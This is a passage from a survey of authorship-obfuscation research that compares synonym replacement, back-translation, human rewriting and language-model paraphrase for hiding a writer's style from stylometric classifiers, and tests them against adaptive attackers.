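The protection almost disappeared, even when the attacker measured exactly the same features. Gröndahl and Asokan found that a much smaller difference was enough to remove most of the protection. Training a random forest involves chance, so they trained a second one on the same data. Mutant-X had disguised 60% of the documents from the first forest but only 17% from the second, so most of its successful edits had depended on chance details of the first training run. Some of that 17% may not be due to Mutant-X, since a new forest also makes new mistakes on unaltered texts.

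A writer can run the same check with little effort by retraining the surrogate with a different random seed and giving it both the draft and the rewrite. If the new copy attributes the rewrite to the writer, the rewrite had either barely crossed the boundary or crossed it at a spot specific to the first copy. The next test is a different type of classifier with the same features, followed by one with different features. It also helps to record how far the top wrong author's score exceeds the writer's, because a gap near zero is a warning even before retraining.

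Published results deserve similar suspicion if the search stops at the first error and the only reported accuracy is for the classifier that guided it. Mahmood and colleagues planned to address both weaknesses by continuing past the first error and scoring candidates against several classifiers. These tests still assume that the attacker doesn't suspect the text has been altered. *A Girl Has A Name* (Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2020) examined whether an attacker can detect obfuscation, and *A Girl Has A Name, And It’s* (Zhai, Rusert and colleagues, 2022) considered attackers who adapt to it.

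### A target that doesn't depend on a classifier

Bevendorff, Potthast and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Authorship Obfuscation*, did without the attacker's classifier. They worked on verification, and stopped editing when a text was far enough from the author's known writing by a general measure of style. Let P be the shares of all three-character sequences in the known writing, Q their shares in the text, and M the average of P and Q. The distance is

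D = √(KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M).

This is the Jensen-Shannon distance, scaled to run from 0 for identical shares to √2 for texts with no sequence in common. Suppose the known writing is half "the" and half "and", while the text is half "the" and half "ing". Each KL term is then 0.5, and D is 1.

Short texts appear further apart, whoever wrote them, because their counts are noisier, so Bevendorff and colleagues made the target distance depend on length. In their training data, the typical distance between texts by different authors was about 2.056 − 0.103 × log₂(length in characters), which gives 0.92 for 2,048 characters and 0.61 for 16,384. A text that reaches this distance is as far from the author's own writing as another person's text usually is. This provides a margin that doesn't depend on any particular classifier.

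The program looks first for sequences that are common in the known writing but already scarce in the text, because removing one of those raises the distance most. It also gives each edit a penalty, which is 40 for cutting out a sequence, 30 for swapping two letters, 10 for a synonym chosen without regard to context, and 4 for a replacement that fits the context. The search estimates the remaining penalty by assuming that D will keep rising at the same rate per penalty point. If edits with a total penalty of 20 have raised D from 0.50 to 0.54 and the target is 0.56, the estimate for the rest is 10. Compared with always making the most effective edit, this search reduced the median total penalty by two thirds, although the median number of edits barely changed (145 instead of 148).

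The edits changed about 3% of the text in pairs of literary texts of roughly 4,000 words each. One verifier, which measures similarity by how well two texts compress together, fell from 71% accuracy to 55%, close to guessing. Another, unmasking, identified 42% of the same-author pairs, down from 63%. Bevendorff and colleagues also tried 14 verifiers from past competitions on four other collections. They measured the probability that a verifier scores a random same-author pair above a random different-author pair. On average, it fell by about 0.1 on three collections and by only 0.03 on the fourth, whose long texts stayed mostly unedited. A few verifiers improved slightly.

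These effects are much smaller than the best figures for Mutant-X, but they are better evidence of protection because the search did not use the verifiers. However, Bevendorff and colleagues judged about half of the changes rather nonsensical. In one science-fiction passage, "planet" became "satellite", "a" became "phi", and "we had" became "w ehad".

### Adding grammar and paraphrase rules

Gröndahl and Asokan's own program, ParChoice, can change more than single words. It turns active sentences into passive ones, and rewrites "John didn't see Mary" as "I don't think that John saw Mary". Simple rules remove commas, switch between full and contracted forms such as "not" and "n't", and swap modal verbs. One rule treats "should" and "must" as equivalent, so a writer reporting a breach of regulations would have to undo that change. The program also uses a database of paraphrases and a dictionary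 of synonyms. It checks that a paraphrase fits the surrounding grammar, so it can replace "I am sorry" with "I regret" only if a clause follows. It can also add or correct typing errors. It combines these changes in many ways, and a classifier selects among the results.

For whole documents, Gröndahl and Asokan used the same genetic search as Mutant-X, but each mutation paraphrased one sentence. They also tried running ParChoice first, then running Mutant-X on any document the classifier still attributed correctly.

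| Measure | Mutant-X | ParChoice | ParChoice, then Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences changed | 71–79% | 6–25% | 14–43% |
| Acceptable paraphrases, of 81 sentences | 32% | 60% | 53% |
| Documents disguised, 5 authors | 60% | 47% | 77% |
| Documents disguised, 10 authors | 87% | 84% | 97% |
| Documents disguised, 45 authors | 96% | 91% | 100% |

ParChoice disguised somewhat fewer documents than Mutant-X in these tests but left many more sentences unchanged. It also made fewer serious mistakes. In the 81 sentences Gröndahl and Asokan checked by hand, Mutant-X had replaced 19 words with their opposites, such as "more" with "less", and ParChoice had replaced one. But ParChoice was also querying the attacker's random forest. When Gröndahl and Asokan retrained the forest, ParChoice's success with five authors fell from 47% to 20%.

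The tests of ParChoice on single sentences are more realistic, because in some of them it had only a surrogate classifier whose design and training data differed from the target's. The classifiers had to choose between two options, such as whether Trump or Obama wrote a sentence. ParChoice lowered the accuracy of a classifier that used standard stylometric features by 34 to 60 percentage points when it could query that classifier, and by 9 to 20 points when it had only the surrogate.

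In practice, ParChoice was largely a careful method of word replacement. Its grammatical changes alone lowered another classifier's accuracy by about 10 points on average, compared with 18 or 19 for either the paraphrase database or the synonym dictionary. Gröndahl and Asokan also noticed that most of the changes in the sentences they read affected a single word.

### Word replacement as a baseline

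Recent papers mostly cite these programs as past work. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (Shokri, Levitan and Levitan, 2025) lists Mutant-X among earlier methods and instead tests paraphrases by language models. *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025) describes early synonym substitution as needing little computation but often harming fluency and coherence.

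*Two Birds with One Stone* (2025) tested Mutant-X against a classifier that had to name the language model that had generated a text. Mutant-X lowered accuracy by only 0.61% for text from OPT-66B and by 9.03% for text from GPT-4. These effects are much smaller than in 2019, but recognising a language model is a different task from recognising a person, so the figures don't show how Mutant-X would now do on human writing. Khan and colleagues provide a closer comparison for human authors. They found that ALISON, a related program that replaces phrases, hid bloggers almost as well as the team's language-model rewrites but produced far less fluent text. Editing words and phrases can therefore still mislead a current classifier, though writers now have more readable alternatives.

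### What the replacements leave alone

A passage from an Agatha Christie novel shows how much of a style survives automatic synonym replacement. *The Sensitivity of Word Embeddings-based Author Detection Models to Semantic-preserving Adversarial Perturbations* (Duncan, Fallas and colleagues, 2021) includes the passage before and after the edits. By a hand count, the program changed 9 of the 81 words. For example, "succession" became "sequence", "desperately" became "urgently", and "steadfast" became "unwavering".

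All six sentences kept their word counts (24, 11, 16, 9, 8 and 13), punctuation and clause order, so the rhythm is practically the same. The adverbs "desperately" and "closely" became "urgently" and "intimately", which also end in "-ly", because a synonym has to be the same part of speech. The only function word that changed was "quite", which became "rather", and not every list of function words includes "quite". A classifier that counted only function words, like the one in Wang's example, would give the two versions almost the same score.

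Mutant-X left similar traces. Its rules allowed it to replace articles and prepositions, but Mahmood and colleagues found that the shares of articles, prepositions and punctuation hardly changed in the disguised documents. Few articles and prepositions probably had a neighbour that was similar enough. The program also swaps words one for one, so it can't change the number of words in a document.

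Most of the 13 words that identified Madison as the author were of this kind. A thesaurus lists "upon" for "on" but nothing for "to", "in" or "and". A writer has to restructure sentences to use those words more or less often.

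## Larger rewrites: new phrasing and rebuilt sentences

Researchers have tried restructuring text by rewriting it by hand in a different style, translating it into another language and back, using a neural network trained to change style, and asking a language model for a paraphrase. All four methods can change sentence length, clause order and the rates of function words. They often protect better than word replacement, but it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the size of the change.

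### Writing differently by hand

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, asked the 45 contributors to the Extended Brennan-Greenstadt corpus to disguise their writing. Each person submitted about 6,500 words of earlier formal prose and then wrote two new essays of about 500 words. In the first, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how. In the second, they narrated a day in their life while imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading an extract from *The Road*. None was a professional writer, and the whole task took about an hour.

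Two of the three classifiers did no better than guessing on the disguised neighbourhood essays. The third, a support vector machine with 557 features, did somewhat better. Several participants said they had "dumbed down" their writing, which is consistent with the measurements. The largest changes were in word length, the number and length of sentences, and the rates of personal pronouns, adjectives and verbs.

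Brennan and colleagues compared these results with the classifiers' accuracy on the participants' earlier writing, where documents by one person often share a subject. The new essays had a new subject, so accuracy would have fallen somewhat even without any disguise. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) measured this effect in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, which repeated the study with new participants. All participants described their neighbourhood, but they were randomly assigned to hide their style, imitate McCarthy, or receive no instruction about style. The researchers also used Google Translate to translate the uninstructed essays and then translate them back. The table gives the accuracy of the support vector machine.

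| Essays | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 15 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 48.9% | 36.6% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Own disguise | 29.4% | 14.0% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Imitation of McCarthy | 34.5% | 21.5% | 19.4% | – |
| No disguise, then via Japanese | 34.8% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| No disguise, then via German | 38.9% | 26.5% | 23.6% | 22.6% |
| No disguise, then via German and Japanese | 39.7% | 28.9% | 25.1% | 23.6% |
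| Random guess | 20% | 10% | 6.7% | 5% |

With ten candidates, the classifier correctly identified only 37% of the writers who had not tried to disguise their writing, so the change of subject probably caused much of the drop that Brennan and colleagues reported. The disguises still helped a good deal, but the classifier did better than chance against all of them except the writers' own disguise with 20 candidates, where it did slightly worse. These percentages are averages over many random sets of candidates, but Wang and colleagues drew the sets from the same 17 to 27 people in each group, so the percentages are less precise than averages over that many independent sets would be.

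A writer can also have other people do the rewriting. In *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing*, Almishari, Oguz and Tsudik (2014) took five reviews by each of 40 Yelp users and paid strangers about 12 cents a review to reword them. The attacker's program compared the five reviews with 95 others by each candidate, using three-letter sequences and pairs of neighbouring parts of speech. Rewriting reduced its accuracy from 95% to 55% with 40 candidates, and from 77.5% to 10% with 1,000. Other workers gave the rewrites an average of 4.29 out of 5 for keeping the meaning.

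The strangers mostly kept the outline of each review. They rearranged the parts of sentences, switched between active and passive, and replaced words with synonyms. Their rewrites may have worked partly because five reviews by one user could end up in the styles of five different people. A whistle-blower who publishes a single document wouldn't get that benefit, and would have to show a stranger the undisguised draft first.

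### Through another language and back

Back-translation needs no skill from the writer. A translation program has to preserve the meaning but can change the wording, and it tends to produce common phrasings. One essay that Wang and colleagues collected contained the sentence "Since I live in a large city, my neighborhood is extremely diverse." After translation through German and Japanese, it read "I live in a big city, so my neighborhood is very diverse." Two of the changes are synonyms that a word-replacement program might have produced. The third turns a subordinate clause into a main one and replaces "since" with "so".

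Machine translation used to give poor results. The translation programs that Brennan and colleagues tried typically lowered the accuracy of two classifiers from about 65% to 50%, and that of a third from about 85% to 75%. They could also ruin a sentence. A line from *The Road* about the things "you put into your head" began with "You are dead" after being translated through German and Japanese and back into English.

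Google replaced its statistical translation system with a neural one in 2016, and Wang and colleagues found that drastic changes of meaning had become rare. Their table shows that translating essays into Japanese and back protected writers about as well as imitating McCarthy did. This comparison with the undisguised essays is cleaner than the one for manual rewriting, because both versions come from the same people. But the program left some short sentences unchanged and copied one participant's misspelling, "optomistic". A writer should therefore correct the spelling before translating. The software should also run on the writer's own computer, since an online service receives the original text.

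Almishari and colleagues tried longer chains of randomly chosen languages, using the older kind of translation. With 1,000 candidates, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 42.5% after four intermediate languages, 31% after seven and 25% after nine. Readers gave the reviews 2.85 out of 5 after nine languages. The researchers then paid workers who could see the originals to repair the translations. The average score rose to 4.12, while accuracy fell further, from 25% to 19%. So repairs don't necessarily restore the original style, at least when someone other than the author makes them.

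### Back-translation against word replacement

The most useful comparison tests different methods against the same attacker on the same documents. In *A Multifaceted Framework to Evaluate Evasion, Content Preservation, and Misattribution*, Altakrori, Scialom and colleagues (2022) did this with back-translation, Mutant-X, Bevendorff's heuristic search, and a simple program that hides random words and has the language model BERT fill the gaps. They used the Brennan-Greenstadt corpus and a collection of Reuters news stories, with five and ten authors from each. Their back-translation used a free neural model that translates between languages such as German and French without going through English.

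Their main attacker was stronger than those used in Mutant-X's original tests. It replaces every uncommon word with asterisks to reduce the influence of a text's topic, then feeds counts of short sequences in the remaining text to a support vector machine. The researchers trained it on unaltered documents and tested it on the altered ones.

| Version | Brennan-Greenstadt, 5 authors | Brennan-Greenstadt, 10 authors | News, 5 authors | News, 10 authors |
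|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.4% | 77.6% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Back-translation | 84.0% | 64.2% | 73.3% | 65.3% |
| Mutant-X | 86.4% | 73.6% | 74.7% | 66.7% |
| Bevendorff's search | 93.5% | 71.1% | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| BERT replacement | 91.5% | 78.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |

Back-translation did best on the Brennan-Greenstadt documents, and Bevendorff's search did slightly better on the news stories, where no method achieved much. With five authors, back-translation's lead over Mutant-X was only 2.4 percentage points, or roughly one document in a test of about 35. Its 9.4-point lead with ten authors is more convincing. The attacker still named most authors correctly after every kind of rewrite.

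The result also depends on what the attacker measures. Altakrori and colleagues repeated the tests with six sets of features. With ten Brennan-Greenstadt authors, accuracy averaged 65.3% on the originals, 58.8% after back-translation, 59.0% after Bevendorff's search and 64.0% after Mutant-X. Back-translation kept its advantage over Mutant-X but lost nearly all its advantage over Bevendorff's search.

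Back-translation can change a sentence's grammatical pattern, which replacing words with synonyms seldom does. When the attacker counted sequences of parts of speech to distinguish five authors, Mutant-X lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 84.7%, and back-translation lowered it to 67.3%. When the attacker counted sequences of words, accuracy was 96.4% both before and after back-translation, so the author's vocabulary and subject matter had evidently survived.

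Altakrori and colleagues also checked the meaning of 212 sentences, about 42 for each version. BLEU, like METEOR, gives higher scores to rewrites that overlap more with the original. It is based on the share of the rewrite's word sequences that also occur in the original, so it is roughly the inverse of PINC. QuestEval generates questions about a text and checks whether the rewrite leads to the same answers.

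| Version | BLEU | METEOR | QuestEval | Attacker's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Back-translation | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| BERT replacement | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Mutant-X | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Bevendorff's search | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.87 |

Back-translation ranks last on overlap and first on QuestEval, while Mutant-X has the best METEOR score and the worst QuestEval score. One would expect this if back-translation changes the wording but preserves the meaning, and Mutant-X keeps most of the words but damages the meaning. However, the QuestEval scores are close together, even an unaltered sentence scores only 0.68, and no human readers judged the sentences.

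The last column, for the ten-author set, concerns the danger of implicating somebody else. If the classifier gives K candidates the probabilities p₁ to p_K, its uncertainty is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, divided by log₂ K.

The result is 0 if the classifier assigns all the probability to one candidate and 1 if it assigns the same probability to each. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.73, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.99. A wrong answer does less harm in the second case, since an employer who looked at the probabilities would have little reason to accuse anyone. Back-translation produced the highest uncertainty on all four sets of authors. Altakrori and colleagues think that it moves texts towards a generic style that belongs to no particular candidate. Mutant-X slightly lowered the attacker's uncertainty on two of the four sets.

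### Networks trained to change style

Translation programs change style as a by-product, but researchers have also trained networks to change it deliberately. This is easiest with examples of the same content in two styles, which few writers have for their own prose. Wang and colleagues describe a network by Emmery and colleagues (2018) that learned from pairs of verses in different English versions of the Bible. It could rewrite a verse in the style of another version, and a strong classifier then did worse than chance on the rewritten verses.

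*A4NT* (2017) does not use such pairs. To hide an attribute of an author, such as age, it trains a rewriting network to fool a classifier that detects the attribute. The network can therefore, in principle, alter any habit that the classifier uses, including word order and sentence length. A second part of the training keeps the rewrite related to the original. In the version that worked better, this part rewards a rewrite if another network could plausibly turn it back into the original.

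The method fooled the classifiers in all three experimental settings but sometimes altered the meaning. Its training favours rewrites that retain enough information to reconstruct the original, an obvious risk for a writer who fears reversal. Altakrori and colleagues excluded trained networks of this type from their comparison, arguing that such networks need too much training data to be practical.

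### Paraphrase by a language model

Pre-trained language models have removed most of that obstacle because they can already paraphrase. Two systems from 2024 have become common points of reference. *JAMDEC* uses small language models and constrained decoding, in which the model builds several possible sentences in parallel and the program keeps likely ones that meet set conditions, such as containing certain words. Its evaluation excludes methods that have already queried the classifier that judges them, which avoids the main weakness in the original tests of Mutant-X. StyleRemix works with seven fixed aspects of style. According to Shokri and colleagues, it adjusts them with LoRA modules, small sets of extra weights that change a language model's behaviour without retraining the whole model. This lets users choose different changes for different authors.

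Khan and colleagues use ordinary prompts instead. A language model first reads five samples of the author's writing and describes their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. It then receives this profile and the text to be disguised, with instructions to suppress the profiled habits but keep the meaning. The method needs no access to the attacker's classifier. They ran it on two models small enough for a personal computer, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and MiniCPM3 with 4 billion.

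They tested it on 15,070 posts by ten bloggers and 3,959 Google reviews by nine reviewers. The attackers were neural classifiers trained on the original texts. The researchers measured them by F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if the classifier finds most of an author's texts and seldom attributes other people's texts to that author. They also compared the profile with two simpler prompts, one asking for a neutral style and the other only for a paraphrase. ALISON is the phrase-replacement program from the previous section.

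| Rewrite | Blogs: BLEU | Blogs: cosine | Blogs: F1 | Reviews: BLEU | Reviews: cosine | Reviews: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 66.5 | 1 | 1 | 76.8 |
| Profile, Llama | 0.023 | 0.70 | 26.0 | 0.022 | 0.71 | 20.8 |
| Neutral style, Llama | 0.018 | 0.69 | 24.1 | 0.027 | 0.75 | 22.6 |
| Plain paraphrase, Llama | 0.034 | 0.75 | 36.6 | 0.039 | 0.79 | 29.4 |
| Profile, MiniCPM | 0.213 | 0.82 | 49.5 | 0.310 | 0.89 | 47.9 |
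| ALISON | 0.094 | 0.70 | 29.5 | 0.094 | 0.61 | 29.7 |

With Llama, the profile lowered F1 by 61% for the bloggers and 73% for the reviewers. With MiniCPM it lowered F1 by only 26% and 38%, so the choice of model mattered more than anything in the prompt. The profile seems to have contributed little, since asking Llama for a neutral style instead worked slightly better on the blogs and only slightly worse on the reviews. Plain paraphrase did the least damage to the content by Khan and colleagues' own cosine scores, and by a measure that gives extra weight to rare words, although they write that it did the most.

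Sentence length appears to be important for short texts. A profile describing only sentence length lowered the reviewers' F1 to 19.3, slightly below the full profile's 20.8. Replacing words one for one could not have had this effect. The method also lowered F1 by more than 85% on reviews from Yelp and the film site IMDB. Khan and colleagues discuss JAMDEC and StyleRemix but did not run either, so their experiments don't show which of the three methods protects best.

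### Size, direction and lost content

Larger rewrites did better than word replacement in several of these studies, but they also differed from it in other ways. The BLEU scores from Altakrori and colleagues roughly measure how much each method changed the text, with a lower score meaning a larger change. Back-translation changed the wording most and hid the ten Brennan-Greenstadt authors best. Among the other three methods, the more a method changed, the less it protected. BERT replacement changed the most and gave no protection, while Bevendorff's search changed slightly less than Mutant-X and gave the most. BERT replaced words at random, and random changes seldom make an author harder to identify.

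The results from Khan and colleagues seem to give more support to larger rewrites. Across the four language-model rewrites, those that kept less of the original wording (lower BLEU) also made authors harder to identify (lower F1), on both the blogs and the reviews. But ALISON kept more of the original wording than plain paraphrase did and hid the bloggers better. It ranks phrases by how much they reveal about an author's style and replaces the most revealing ones, so each change gives more protection.

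Loss of content is another explanation. If a blogger always writes about the same band, a rewrite that drops the band's name will lower the attacker's accuracy without changing the style. Llama's rewrites had lower cosine scores than MiniCPM's, so some of their extra protection could have come from dropping content. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that F1 can't distinguish a disguised style from missing content.

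An extreme case appears among their comparisons. Some methods add random noise to the choice of words in order to obtain differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about the input. With the strongest noise in the experiment, the bloggers' F1 fell to 7.1. The perplexity of the text, which measures how improbable another language model finds it, rose from 41 to 8,770, so it was practically gibberish. A common summary score still ranked this version first. The score is

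γ = (cosine after / cosine before) − (F1 after / F1 before),

which comes to 0.59 − 0.11 = 0.48 for the gibberish and 0.31 for the Llama rewrites with a profile. Khan and colleagues take γ from earlier work, including *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* by Mattern and colleagues (2022), who had combined paraphrase with differential privacy. They add a second version that penalises high perplexity, and on that one the Llama rewrites win easily, by 0.44 to 0.19.

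Experiments with repeated translation also don't settle whether larger changes protect writers better. Attribution accuracy fell steadily as Almishari and colleagues added languages, and this is the closest these studies come to testing the size of a change while keeping the method constant. But each added language also brought more randomness and lost more meaning. When Wang and colleagues translated essays through German and then Japanese, the classifier correctly identified more writers than when they used Japanese alone.

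The size of a change also depends on whether a person or a program is reading the text. In *Occluded Oculus* (2026), Dilworth compared translation, paraphrase and imitation by a language model with a fourth technique, which inserts invisible characters, replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets and uses British spellings. The fourth technique worked best. A person would notice almost nothing, but for a program that reads raw characters, nearly every word had changed. The evidence is slight, since it comes from one essay and three candidate authors. Ordinary text cleaning can also remove most of these changes.

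A better test would apply one paraphrasing method, with one target style, to a tenth, half and then all of a document's sentences, and have readers check that each version kept the original meaning. Until someone runs that test, Wang's suggestion that reorganised text is potentially the stronger defence remains plausible, mainly because reorganising can change writing habits that word replacement can't, though how far a rewrite should go is a separate question.

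### Choosing a style to move towards

Any rewrite that leaves one style ends up in another. The writer can aim for a generic style, a particular person's style, or the style of a group of people who already write similarly.

Language models and translation programs tend to write in a generic style by default. Shokri and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tripto and colleagues, who found that language models impose their own distinctive style when they paraphrase. This may suit a writer, as long as the new style doesn't resemble another suspect's. Brennan and colleagues noticed that the classifiers attributed many of the disguised essays to the same few participants. If most people hide by using short sentences and simple words, a colleague who always writes that way could get the blame.

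This danger is explicit when a writer imitates a particular person. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) treats imitation as an attack on the imitated author. When McCarthy was added to the list of candidates, the imitators in the 2012 study succeeded up to 67% of the time, depending on the classifier. Imitating a famous novelist is fairly harmless, because he would not be a suspect in a case such as a leaked company memo. But imitation may not be the most effective disguise. It worked better than the participants' own methods in 2012, when the two essays had different subjects, but worse in the replication, where everyone wrote about the same subject. The 2012 imitators also had to write in the third person, which changed their pronouns however well they imitated him.

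Imitating an invented person would avoid directing blame at a real one. Dilworth asked a language model to make up a random persona and rewrite the text in that persona's voice. The personas were less random than requested, since the first one was Brazilian in most runs.

The main evidence for choosing a similar group is the result from Backes and colleagues, which favoured a writer's nearest stylistic neighbours. A smaller change in style should also put less of the message at risk. But the writer needs samples of other people's work to find these neighbours, and the neighbours are useful only if the attacker also considers them suspects. They are a poor choice against authorship verification because their style is already close to the writer's own.

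## Testing against an attacker who expects the rewriting

Programs such as Mutant-X edit a text until a surrogate model attributes it to somebody else, so the surrogate's error is very little evidence that the rewrite will fool an attacker. In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker used an ordinary classifier trained on unaltered texts and didn't suspect any rewriting. A more capable attacker could use a different classifier, train it on rewritten texts, work back from the rewrite to the original, or look for signs of alteration. The writer can test a rewrite against each of these methods.

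### A different classifier

Mutant-X's protection almost disappeared when its texts were tested on a classifier other than the one that had guided it. Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to fix this by guiding Mutant-X with the votes of ten support vector machines, each trained on 30 features drawn at random from a standard stylometric set. They also removed the stopping rule, so it kept editing after the first misclassification. For comparison, they ran the same program with one support vector machine or one random forest guiding it.

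The experiment used groups of five authors from the Brennan-Greenstadt corpus and tested eleven classifiers on the edited documents. The table shows how often some of the classifiers misattributed the documents.

| Attacker's classifier | Guide: one support vector machine | Guide: one random forest | Guide: ten voting machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, same features | 93.7% | 26.2% | 61.0% |
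| Random forest, same features | 1.6% | 28.2% | 18.4% |
| Neural network, same features | 10.1% | 14.6% | 21.9% |
| Support vector machine, other features | 5.0% | 24.0% | 32.0% |
| Neural network, other features | 16.9% | 25.2% | 31.0% |
| Average of all eleven | 18.3% | 21.7% | 38.0% |

The averages overstate how well the edits guided by the single support vector machine worked, because they include tests against that same classifier. Against the other classifiers, those edits worked about 11% of the time, compared with 21% for edits guided by the random forest and 35% for edits guided by the ensemble. Using several guides helps a good deal, but even with the ensemble, the other classifiers still named the right author for about 65% of the documents.

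Haroon and colleagues explain the failures by looking at which features matter most to each guide. For one of the support vector machine's boundaries, the top five were the rates of "by", "and", "was", "in" and "that". The random forest's top five included the letter "a", the digit 1, "is" and "had". Edits aimed at "by" and "that" can leave the features the random forest relies on unchanged, much as the writer's changes in the invented example did nothing against the third model. Each member of the ensemble had only 30 features, so Mutant-X had to disturb a wider range of writing habits to change the ensemble's vote.

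The ensemble's texts were also the least like the originals, averaging a METEOR score of 0.36, against 0.40 for the support vector machine and 0.42 for the random forest. Haroon and colleagues think that transfer requires larger changes. Their figures only partly support this, because the random forest's texts stayed closest to the originals and still transferred about twice as well as the support vector machine's. They didn't vary how much Mutant-X could change a text while keeping the same guide, so the effect of the amount of change alone is unknown.

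Ensembles whose members often disagreed transferred worse as guides, although Haroon and colleagues had expected them to work best. Disagreement lowers an ensemble's confidence even when it is right, and Mutant-X uses that confidence to choose its edits. Dividing the features by type or at random made little difference (an average of 37.1% by type and 38.0% at random). Haroon and colleagues still regard random groups as safer, because an attacker can't easily predict them and train a classifier to recognise the result.

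### A classifier trained on rewritten texts

An adaptive attacker, who knows or guesses the defence and adjusts to it, can run the suspected tool on the candidates' known writing and train a classifier on the output. The classifier learns what each candidate's writing looks like after rewriting, so the attacker never has to recover the original text.

Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, tried this on 15 bloggers, with 80 posts by each for training and 20 for testing. The writer used either Mutant-X or DS-PAN, a rule-based program that switches between contractions and full forms, deletes linking phrases and parenthetical remarks, and substitutes synonyms. The attacker's classifier was a random forest, and random guessing would have been right 6.7% of the time.

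| Attacker's training texts | Accuracy on unaltered posts | Accuracy on DS-PAN's posts | Accuracy on Mutant-X's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| DS-PAN's output | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Mutant-X's output | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| Output of both | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Output of both, and originals | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

Mutant-X at first protected the bloggers better than DS-PAN did, but an attacker who knew they had used Mutant-X regained all but one percentage point of the lost accuracy. Against DS-PAN, the attacker regained about two thirds. An attacker who knew only that the writer had used one of the two tools could train on the output of both and still do well. Training on the original posts too prepared the attacker for text that nobody had altered, but accuracy on unaltered posts was still reduced by about ten points.

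When the attacker guessed the wrong tool, training on its output helped in only one of the two cases. Training on DS-PAN's output raised accuracy on Mutant-X's posts from 44.3% to 57.3%. Training on Mutant-X's output didn't help against DS-PAN: accuracy was 48.5%, slightly below the ordinary classifier's 50.7%. This last result doesn't fit Zhai and colleagues' claim that training on obfuscated documents always tends to help, although the gap is only six or seven posts out of 300. A rewriting method can evidently keep much of its value when the attacker doesn't have it.

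DS-PAN makes more changes than Mutant-X, and more significant ones. Its METEOR score averaged 0.38, compared with 0.46 for Mutant-X. Zhai and colleagues suggest that this is why retraining recovered less of the accuracy lost to DS-PAN. They may be right, but the tools differ in other ways. Gröndahl and Asokan found that Mutant-X's edits mostly fail against a second forest trained on the same unaltered texts. If the ordinary classifier in the table was the forest that guided Mutant-X, part of the recovery may come from replacing that forest. Testing a second forest trained only on the originals would have settled this, but Zhai and colleagues report no such test.

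The averages also don't show how much results differed between people. Even without retraining, the attacker identified all of one blogger's posts after DS-PAN had rewritten them. For another blogger, the attacker never identified more than 35% of the posts. A writer can find out how identifiable they remain by putting the surrogate's training texts through the same rewriting method, retraining the surrogate, and then testing it on the rewrite.

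### Working backwards from the edits

Wang argues that more complex perturbations are harder to reverse, and considers fixed rules especially vulnerable. The main evidence comes from Le, Safavi-Naini and Galib (2015), who attacked two earlier methods in *Secure Obfuscation of Authoring Style*.

Le and colleagues argue that an attacker could identify Madison as the author despite Kacmarcik and Gamon's method for disguising his writing, though they report no test of this on documents. As they describe the method, the writer shifts the frequency of each revealing word towards that of the candidate author whose usual rate is furthest from the writer's own. An attacker with the same reference texts can produce the same list of words and, for each one, find the candidate whose usual rate is furthest from the rate in the disguised text. If it is the same candidate every time, the attacker concludes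 that this candidate is the author, without having to restore the original wording. When the only candidates are Hamilton and Madison, a text that avoids Madison's habits for every word on the list is probably Madison's.

The other method was Anonymouth, a program that helps writers adjust nine simple measures, such as average sentence length and syllables per word. For each measure, it groups other authors' values into clusters and gives the writer the centre of one cluster as a target. It favours clusters that contain many authors and lie far from the writer's own value. The clustering starts from a random point but usually produces much the same clusters, so an attacker can work out which targets each candidate author would have received and compare them with the published text. When Le and colleagues ranked ten candidates this way, the true author was among the top two for 14 of 32 documents,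 or 44%, compared with 20% for a random choice.

Le and colleagues' own version lets the writer pick a cluster, possibly at random, and then uses a random point inside it as the target. The attacker can no longer compute the targets, so the researchers compared each disguised text with the candidates' own values instead. This put the true author in the top two for 3 of 20 documents, slightly below chance. A test this small can't rule out a modest advantage for the attacker, but the result is clearly lower than Anonymouth's 44%.

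Wang says the randomised version reduced the classifier's accuracy from 86% to 5%, but these figures come from different documents. The 86% is the classifier's accuracy on a public collection by ten authors, and the 5% is the one document in 20 that the participants failed to disguise. Wang also warns that people other than the original authors did the rewriting, which would have introduced new styles. Le and colleagues are less definite, writing that the participants contributed documents and that each obfuscated at least two. In either case, the classifier used only the nine measures that the program had helped people to change. When Le and colleagues replaced the public collection with texts by ten new authors, the classifier's probability for the true author rose for every document they tested.

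The participants' edits were apparently quite light. In the example that Le and colleagues print, the writer replaced another researcher's name with "the previous work" and changed most of the sentences, usually by only a word or two. The writer even left in the slip "the reasons are follows". The attack failed because the targets were unpredictable, which didn't require a large change.

### Size and randomness

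The size of a change and its randomness affect reversal differently. Suppose that the attacker wants to recover the original wording one word at a time. If y is a word in the published text, the best guess is the word x that maximises

Pr(y | x) × Pr(x),

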